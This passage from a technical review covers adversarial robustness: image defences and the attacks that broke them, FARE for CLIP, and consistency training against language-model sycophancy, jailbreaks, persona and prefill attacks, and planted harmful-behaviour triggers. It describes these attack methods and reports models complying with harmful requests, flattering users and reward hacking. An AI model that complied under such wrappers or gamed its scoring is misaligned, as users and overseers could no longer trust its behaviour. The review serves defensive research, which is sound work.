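| Mustafa and colleagues | 32.32% | 8.16% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| MMC | 31.40% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| MMC with adversarial training | 55.00% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
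| Feature Scattering | 60.60% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Triplet loss | 50.03% | 49.65% | 56.98% | 47.41% |

Much of the robustness reported for Mustafa and colleagues' network came from testing it with a poorly tuned attack, since the self-tuning attack APGD-CE alone cut the network's accuracy to 8%.

With MMC, the problem is instead that the gradient of the cross-entropy can vanish. Suppose an image's features lie on the right class's point, and the squared distance to every other point is 200. If an attack treats these distances as logits, each wrong class gets a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. Tramèr and colleagues therefore attacked the distances to the class points directly, which brought accuracy below 0.5%.

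The clean-only methods share a more basic weakness, which is that training on clean images can move classes apart but doesn't limit how far an attack can shift an image's features. If the features of two classes lie a distance $D$ apart and an attack within the budget can shift an image's features by up to $S$, an image in the middle of its class is safe if $S<D/2$. If a network multiplies all its features by ten, a separation of 2 and a shift of 1.5 become 20 and 15, and the attack still succeeds. MMC's fixed points rule out this rescaling, but the network's features can still change steeply close to each training image. The ordinary networks of Su and colleagues had the same weakness. Their classes were tight and evenly separated, but the networks had no robustness.

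Two more entries near the bottom of the RobustBench leaderboard fit this pattern. ClusTR, which trains features to form clusters, has 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Manifold Regularization, which encourages similar outputs for neighbouring inputs, has 1.35%.

The triplet loss held up much better. Its baseline in the original paper had 87.14% clean accuracy, the same as the network by Mądry and colleagues that scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. If the two are the same network, the gain from the triplet loss falls from 4.8 points to 3.4 under AutoAttack.

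### Consistency as a detector

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke used consistency to detect attacks on an already trained network. One protects speech recognition by checking that the transcription of the first part of a recording matches the start of the full transcription. An attack that optimised both transcriptions together fooled it every time, with distortions only about 12% larger than those needed to fool an undefended system. The other two test images by adding noise.

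*The Odds are Odd* (2019) compares an image's logits with those of a copy with random noise added, and rejects the image if they differ too much. The attacker's answer is to pick a clean image $x^*$ from another class and look for a perturbation that minimises

$$\|g(x')-g(x^*)\|_2^2 .$$

One attack gives the adversarial image nearly the same logits as an ordinary clean image, and the image then tends to respond to noise as a clean one does. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%, and averaging the gradient over many noise samples reduced it to 0%.

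The other image detector assumes that clean images keep their label under noise and lie close to a decision boundary, and that no adversarial example can do both. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original for an image with both properties. This attack reduced accuracy to below 1%. Against both image detectors, the attacker could make a misclassified image as consistent as a clean one.

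Some of the thirteen defences failed for simpler reasons. One trains several networks to make diverse predictions, and its designers had tested it against an attack of only ten small steps. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual one, tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%, and a further attack lowered it to 0%.

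Adversarial training does not always make a weak defence robust. The k-winners-take-all method keeps only the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the gradient is almost useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of each image, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack used in training had probably relied on the same poor gradients. Even a low AutoAttack score can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack measured 18.50% accuracy for another network of this type, but RobustBench now lists 7.40% after a longer attack.

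### Feature pattern consistency

The most impressive result for training without attacks comes from Hu, Ye and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint* (2024). They define the pattern of a feature vector $h$ as the relative sizes of its entries:

$$p=\frac{h-\bar h}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of the entries and $\sigma(h)$ their standard deviation. The features (1, 2, 6) have the pattern (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), and so do (2, 4, 12). Each class has a target pattern $d_y$ at each constrained layer, which the network learns along with its weights. Training adds random noise within the attack budget to every image, drops a random subset of feature maps at some layers, and minimises

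$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{l}\|p_l-d_{l,y}\|_1 .$$

The noise simulates the misleading features that an attack adds, and dropping maps simulates the loss of the useful features it suppresses. Both are used only during training, and they add no computation to the finished network.

On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 65.58% under PGD, while TRADES reached 84.60% and 50.71% in the same comparison. If the 65.58% held under AutoAttack, it would rank about fifteenth on RobustBench. It is nearly twice the accuracy under PGD of BPFC, which also trains on randomly altered copies but used a smaller network.

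Hu and colleagues checked for gradient masking in three ways. Accuracy was higher under FGSM (69.33%) than under PGD, and higher under a black-box attack (71.98%) than under the white-box one. The gradient of the loss was nonzero, with an average length of 1.77, compared with 0.46 for an undefended network. They also tested two other attacks. Accuracy was 62.84% under AutoPGD and 65.72% under a version of PGD that averages over randomness.

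These checks can detect only some failures. The network of Mustafa and colleagues also did better under a black-box attack than under APGD-CE, yet it had almost no robustness. A few large values can make the average gradient large even when many gradients are zero. Misclassified images usually have large gradients, and this network misclassifies about twice as many clean images as the undefended one, which could raise its average.

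The results for older defences are a stronger reason for doubt. In the same comparison, the method of Mustafa and colleagues kept 24.20% accuracy under PGD and MMC kept 25.12%, but Croce and Hein had measured 0.28% and 0.00% for these methods under AutoAttack. Although the architectures differ, an evaluation in which two broken defences still classify about a quarter of images correctly cannot establish that a third defence is sound.

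Hu and colleagues' experiments on VGG-16, an older and simpler network, add to the doubt:

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.21% | 0.00% |
| Noise only | 92.08% | 0.11% |
| Dropped maps only | 91.38% | 17.62% |
| Pattern penalty only | 92.64% | 2.82% |
| All three | 89.42% | 74.37% |
| All three, with FGSM examples in place of noise | 82.21% | 46.17% |
| All three, with standard dropout | 87.63% | 3.07% |

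Standard dropout also removes features at random, but it enlarges the remaining ones to compensate. If it removes a fifth of them, it multiplies the rest by 1.25. Multiplying all the features by the same number doesn't change their pattern, so this rescaling should have little effect on the penalty, yet it removes almost all the robustness. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty acting on the enlarged features rather than the original ones.

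Another possibility is gradient masking. Without the compensation, later layers receive larger inputs at test time than in training, because no features are missing. A factor of 1.25 per layer could grow to about 9 over ten layers. Logits that large would saturate the cross-entropy on most images and give steep gradients on the misclassified ones, which would also fit the high average. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by dividing the logits by a constant before attacking. When Croce and Hein did this with a different network, PGD became much more effective.

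One table in the paper labels the 74.37% figure as accuracy under an l-infinity attack, while another labels it as accuracy under a Euclidean attack. If the first label is right, a small network trained without adversarial examples would outperform every model on RobustBench.

Hu and colleagues' main results do not include the full AutoAttack ensemble or an attack designed to break their defence. Such a targeted attack could pick a wrong class $k$, reduce $\|p_l(x')-d_{l,k}\|_1$ at the constrained layers, and then finish with the usual label loss. Until someone tries this, the 65.58% is best read as an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower.

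### What leads RobustBench

RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It ranks networks by the second figure. In April 2026, these were the first seven on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget:

| Rank | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
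| 2 | Network 1 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, a robust and an ordinary network combined | 50 million | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | Network 4 with MeanSparse | 50 million | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

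Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced the basic recipe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and trained network 5 with images from a diffusion model. Network 4 uses a different architecture. For networks 1 and 3, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used more data and computation, as described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained with the TRADES loss with $\beta=5$, a 10-step attack, label smoothing and weight averaging.

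The leading networks therefore use a consistency term that compares outputs, and none of the seven appears to penalise differences between clean and attacked hidden features during training. The original TRADES network scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, so more data, larger networks and better training settings have raised accuracy by about 20 points with much the same loss. The quality of the synthetic images also seems to matter. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an older generator scores 63.38%, while one trained with 20 million from a newer generator scores 67.31%.

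*MeanSparse* (2024) does act on features, but only after training. Before each activation function, if a feature's value is close to its average over the training set, the method replaces it with that average. If the average is 2 and the band extends 0.2 on each side, every value from 1.8 to 2.2 becomes 2. This removes small disturbances, as rounding does for pixels, and it has the same two drawbacks. A change from 2.19 to 2.21 becomes a jump from 2 to 2.21, and the gradient is zero inside the band.

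When the attack used an approximate gradient for the band, both MeanSparse networks were less robust than the networks they modify, by 0.6 and 2.1 points. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse the most robust model based on its raw AutoAttack figure of 75.28%.

The entry in sixteenth place failed in a similar way. It takes an existing network and adds a block meant to draw the features of a perturbed image back towards a stable point. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when adversarial examples built on the original network were added. The original network has a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so the added block seems to have made it less robust.

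The highest leaderboard entry whose training loss directly compares clean and attacked hidden features appears to be the one trained with the triplet loss, in 77th place. This is weak evidence against newer methods, because Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 entries from after 2024. The largest network that Huang and colleagues trained with their diffusion target would rank third, and the same network trained without the feature term would rank fourth.

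More scale will not close the remaining gap cheaply. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss of many networks with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ remains. They predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best network. In their small human study, people also scored about 90%, because some attacked images no longer looked like their original class.

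### Tests for a new consistency defence

Testing should start with AutoAttack on the whole test set. A network with 50% robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 on all 10,000, and many of the gains from feature matching are below 1.6. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) is a good example of how to report such results. It reports 50.45% for a fast training method, with a spread of 0.20 over four runs, and includes an attack that is not part of AutoAttack.

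The attack needs testing too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn about unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets, and rank implementations by their performance under the same conditions. A simple control is to run the planned evaluation on a defence that others have already broken, such as MMC. If that defence survives, the evaluation is too weak.

A consistency defence should also be tested with attacks on the features or outputs it keeps consistent. One attack should maximise the consistency penalty, as Addepalli and colleagues did for BPFC. Another should move the image's features towards those of clean images in a wrong class, where the network may be just as consistent. For LFRC, the attacker would have to perturb a whole batch together. If the defence modifies an existing network, it should also be tested on adversarial examples generated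 from the original network.

The comparison network should have well-tuned training settings, since these can change robust accuracy by more than most consistency terms do. Experiments also need several random seeds for the same reason.

Finally, the designers should release trained weights and working code. Carlini and colleagues found 211 varied defence papers with public code, but could get the code to work for only 46 of them, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They asked AI agents to break the working defences, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. Those agents used models from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Adding an attack by a current agent to these tests would take little effort, though a failed attack would be little evidence that the defence is robust.

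## Does feature consistency protect vision-language and language models?

Many systems that answer questions about pictures share one component, the image encoder of CLIP. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images. CLIP's image encoder turns pictures into feature vectors and its text encoder does the same for sentences, with training making the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. This lets CLIP sort pictures into classes it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares a picture's vector with those of sentences such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog" and picks the closest. LLaVA, an open model that chats about images, feeds the same encoder's features to a language model. An attack that works on the encoder can therefore affect every system built on it, and making the encoder more robust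 can protect them all.

### Keeping CLIP's features under attack

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, freeze a copy $\phi_0$ of the original image encoder and fine-tune another copy $\phi$. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2 .$$

A 10-step PGD attack searches for the permitted image $z$ whose features are furthest from the original features of the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. As in TRADES, the attack maximises the same disagreement that the loss penalises. FARE needs no labels because the frozen target prevents the encoder from giving every image the same features. Two passes through ImageNet are enough, which is about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

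The clean image is a permitted $z$, so a small loss also keeps clean features close to the originals, which lets LLaVA use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's features move by a distance $d$, their cosine similarity to any sentence changes by at most $2d/\|\phi_0(x)\|$. If the original feature vector has length 10 and the features move by 1, the similarity changes by at most 0.2.

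An earlier method, TeCoA (2023), instead trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet pictures by comparing them with the class names. This does not protect the picture's relation to other words. Its cosine-based loss also does not constrain the length of the feature vector, although LLaVA's language model receives the full vector, including its length.

The table compares encoders trained and attacked with a budget of 4 grey levels. Caption scores are for LLaVA and measure overlap with captions written by people, and can exceed 100. The other columns give zero-shot accuracy. Each cell shows the clean result, then the attacked one:

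| Encoder | Captions (COCO) | ImageNet | 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.9% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 / 35.3 | 75.2% / 44.3% | 54.2% / 31.9% |
| FARE | 102.4 / 40.9 | 70.4% / 33.3% | 61.1% / 32.4% |

TeCoA is far more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE leads by 6.9 points on clean images but only 0.5 under attack. When both methods were trained with a perturbation budget of 2 and attacked with a budget of 4, FARE fell 6.5 points behind on those datasets. For classification, FARE's main benefit is therefore that it preserves more of CLIP's existing abilities.

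Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as a fake warning to sell shares. With 10,000 steps and a budget of 4, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts on the original encoder and in none on FARE. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The number of steps mattered, as it did for ALP. A 500-step attack was much less successful even on the original encoder.

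FARE protected less completely against jailbreaks, which try to get a model to fulfil harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests without an attack, 24 under an image attack with a budget of 16, and 36 with a budget of 64. With FARE, it complied with 13, 15 and 23. FARE removed most of the effect of the weaker attack, but it can't stop LLaVA from fulfilling requests it would grant without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it might overestimate robustness.

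### Is CLIP the right target?

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying close to CLIP's features limits how robust an encoder can become. They retrained LLaVA with encoders adversarially trained on web-scale images and captions. Under strong attacks, the resulting models outperformed those using encoders like FARE by an average of 28 points on caption scores and 11.7% on visual questions. The new encoders had also received far more adversarial training, and the language model had adapted to them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of no longer matching CLIP's features.

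The encoder does seem to limit how robust the full model can be. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, both clean and attacked performance got worse. With a robust encoder, the same training added 1.9 points on captions and 4.3% on questions. The encoder's size also matters. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports that small robust encoders lost much of their robustness when a linear layer mapped their features onto CLIP's, while large ones kept it.

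Malik and colleagues also found that random changes to the image at test time brought an ordinary LLaVA close to the robust models. The attacker in this test did not know about the changes. Some of Guo and colleagues' image transformations also looked strong against attackers who did not know about them, but adaptive attacks later broke them.

Another successor, CARE (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*), trains a TeCoA-style encoder and a FARE-style encoder side by side. Each also learns to match the other on clean images, and the final encoder is a running average of both sets of weights. With a budget of 4, CARE kept 47.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 34.5% on the 13 other datasets, beating both methods in the table above. With a smaller encoder it still led on the other datasets, but its 25.4% on ImageNet was below TeCoA's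 28.6%. CARE did not improve on FARE in captioning under the strongest attack, where LLaVA's average score was 31.9 with either encoder.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) drops the frozen target and trains on attacked web images paired with their real captions, much as CLIP was trained. It reports 56.07% clean accuracy and 33.62% under AutoAttack, averaged over 14 datasets, but with a perturbation budget of only 1 grey level.

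### From pixels to characters

CLIP's text encoder can also be attacked. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) apply FARE's loss to sentences, limiting how many characters an attacker may insert, delete or replace instead of how much the pixels may change. Their training attack, LEAF, tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that changes the features most, then tries 50 random characters there. This training raised accuracy under a one-character attack from 44.5% to 63.3% on a news classification task.

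Replacing the search with a single random edit still gave 9.9 points of that gain, more than half. By contrast, the random noise in stability training barely helped image networks, probably because an image allows many more perturbations. A 100-character sentence with an alphabet of 100 symbols has only about 20,000 one-character edits, so random training edits have a fair chance of being close to a harmful one.

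Even a one-character edit can change the meaning of a text, a problem that a small pixel budget mostly avoids for images. For example, an encoder trained to treat "cat" and "car" alike loses a useful distinction. LEAF therefore rejects edits that create new English words. Without this rule, clean ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% before the text encoder was fine-tuned. Larger edits make it harder to preserve meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that 56.5% of one set of word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence.

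### Plain prompts and wrapped prompts

For a language model, the clean input is a plain prompt, and the adversarial input is the same prompt with added text that should not affect the answer. The added text might be a user's remark that they prefer a wrong option, which invites sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), or a role-play that serves as a jailbreak. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train models to treat the prompt with added text as if it were the plain one.

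They compare two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which dates from 2024, works on outputs. The model first answers the plain prompt $p$, and then learns to give that answer $y$ to the wrapped prompt $p'$. In the notation of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{BCT}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid p'),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid p),$$

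where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an answer and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the features. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, keeps one vector for each token, which is a word or part of a word. In every layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, and these running totals form the residual stream. If $h_{t,l}$ is the vector of token $t$ after layer $l$, ACT minimises the average over tokens and layers of

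$$\big\|h_{t,l}(p';\theta)-h_{t,l}(p;\theta_0)\big\|^2 .$$

Like FARE, ACT keeps the clean side fixed. It compares only the final run of tokens that both prompts share, because matching every position made training unstable.

Irpan and colleagues first tested how much perfect agreement between activations would help. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, they replaced the wrapped prompt's activations with the plain prompt's at every layer and position. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, up from 49%. ACT reached 64%, about two-fifths of that gain.

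On the four open models tested, BCT raised resistance to wrong suggestions by 10 to 13 percentage points and ACT raised it by 11 to 15. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model, already resisted them 86% of the time and gained only 3.2 points from BCT and 0.7 from ACT. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed little, though ACT lowered it by about 2.5 points on the smallest model and on Gemini.

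The results for jailbreaks were much less even. The next table gives the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered:

| Model | Jailbroken: before / ACT / BCT | Harmless answered: before / ACT / BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 16.9% / 2.1% | 95.2% / 93.3% / 92.2% |
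| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 13.5% / 3.5% | 93.3% / 95.2% / 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 72.4% / 33.7% | 98.1% / 100.0% / 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 56.3% / 11.0% | 97.1% / 100.0% / 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 52.2% / 2.9% | 98.1% / 95.2% / 73.1% |

BCT stops far more jailbreaks but makes models, especially Gemini, refuse more harmless requests. This is probably because Irpan and colleagues trained only on requests that the model refused in plain form but granted when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. The training targets are therefore all refusals, and a model can lower the loss by refusing more often in general. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would fix this. The figures for harmless requests come from only 105 prompts, chosen because they look dangerous.

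BCT and ACT also change a model in different ways. When Gemma 3 4B was trained with BCT, its activations for plain and wrapped prompts moved further apart, even though its outputs came to agree. ACT brought the activations closer together but hardly reduced the BCT loss. On Gemini, using both losses worked about as well against jailbreaks as using BCT alone.

### Matching attention and MLP states

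Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) add two more targets in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) penalises the cosine distance between each MLP's internal activations on the plain and wrapped prompts. Attention consistency training (AttCT) penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The researchers train small matrices added to the attention layers and use the original model as the fixed reference.

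The methods were tested on several threats. In a persona attack, the prompt lists harmless facts about someone's life until the model takes on that person's identity. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own answer, such as "Sure, here is how". In the frustration test, the model's answers are rejected for 20 turns, after which Gemma often produces text that resembles distress.

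| Test | Untrained | BCT | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic bias, relative to untrained | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| ClearHarm requests granted | 35% | 36% | – | 37% | 27% |
| Harmful personas adopted | 93% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Alignment score with benign personas (of 100) | 90 | 100 | 96 | 60 | 98 |
| Extra compliance from prefills, Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 0% | 80% | – | 36% |
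| High distress at turn 20, open-ended tasks | 62% | 0% | 90% | 89% | 85% |

The first two rows are averages over five models. Matching representations almost removed sycophantic bias, while BCT did little against either sycophancy or jailbreaks. BCT's weak result conflicts with the results of Irpan and colleagues, who trained different weights and tuned the learning rate for each method. BCT may therefore have had too little training here. AttCT's effect on jailbreaks varied by model, which the average doesn't show. It halved the rate on both Gemma models but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything beforehand.

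MLPCT stopped the model from adopting harmful personas, but it also lowered the alignment score with benign personas from 90 to 60. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the model lost the ability to engage constructively with biographical facts. The score was exactly 60 for all 20 benign personas and exactly 100 for all 24 harmful ones. That is odd for a model that supposedly ignores personas, so the answers need checking.

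Matching representations in the prompt can't work against prefill attacks. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text the attacker adds after the prompt doesn't change any activations within it. The activations for the plain and wrapped versions already match, so the loss provides no training signal. BCT trains on the positions where the prefill acts, and it reduced the attack's effect to zero on both models tested. ACT should have had no effect, but it more than doubled the attack's effect on Gemma and cut another model's MMLU accuracy from 59% to 51%. Common optimisers rescale small gradients, so rounding errors may have pushed the weights in arbitrary directions. MLPCT alone also damaged the model's coherence, and it worked only in combination with BCT.

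Frustration poses a related problem because the plain prompt contains only the question, so most of the 20-turn conversation has no clean counterpart to match. All three representation methods made distress more common on open-ended tasks. Ordinary instruction training also did, raising its rate to 78%, so consistency training accounts for only part of the increase.

BCT can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. After Gemma was trained against frustration, its average alignment score fell from 78 to 48 when persona facts came after the question, perhaps because it had learned to cooperate calmly with any request. It is unclear how that training affected responses to harmful requests, because Gautam and colleagues report 0.87 as the share of harmful requests refused in one table and as the share of attacks that succeeded in another.

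The remaining test concerned hidden triggers. Developers can fine-tune a model on harmful data under a prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour appears mainly when that prompt is present. On one dataset, adding the prompt back made 29% to 40% of answers misaligned. BCT, the only consistency method tested, reduced this to nearly zero using fewer than 200 of each model's own clean answers.

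In a summary of the work, Gautam and colleagues recommend matching representations when every wrapped token has a clean counterpart, and BCT when the failure develops during the response. Their results fit this rule except on persona attacks, where BCT did best even though the questions have clean counterparts.

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency methods reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. It attributes the increase to sycophantic answers already being consistent, so that training for agreement reinforced them. Two versions of a model labelling the same prompts disagreed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy.

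### Testing without a pixel budget

For vision-language models, attacks on the image still have a limit on how much they can change the pixels, and researchers can run AutoAttack or a similar gradient attack through the whole system. A text jailbreak has no such limit and can add hundreds of words, so people must judge whether the request is still the same. Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of a gradient and must search among replacement words.

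There is no fixed set of attacks here equivalent to AutoAttack. Irpan and colleagues tested their models on a fixed list of wrappers, some of them absent from training, and used another language model to judge the answers. On deliberately difficult cases, their own labels agreed with the judge 91% of the time on harmful answers and 79% on refusals of harmless requests. They did not search for new wrappers that would defeat the trained models, and the training did not include such a search either. BCT and ACT use wrappers written in advance, much as BPFC uses random copies, whereas FARE involves a search for the worst image at every training step.

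The success rates are also averages over attempts, so they don't show how many requests an attacker could get through by trying every wrapper. Irpan and colleagues had 1,068 ClearHarm attempts, and Gautam and colleagues put the number of underlying requests at 179, which suggests about six wrappers per request. The 2.9% success rate against Gemini after BCT therefore means 31 attempts succeeded. If each involved a different request, an attacker who tried all six wrappers would succeed on 17% of the requests. A test closer to AutoAttack would search for new wrappers against each trained model and count a request as safe only if every wrapper failed.
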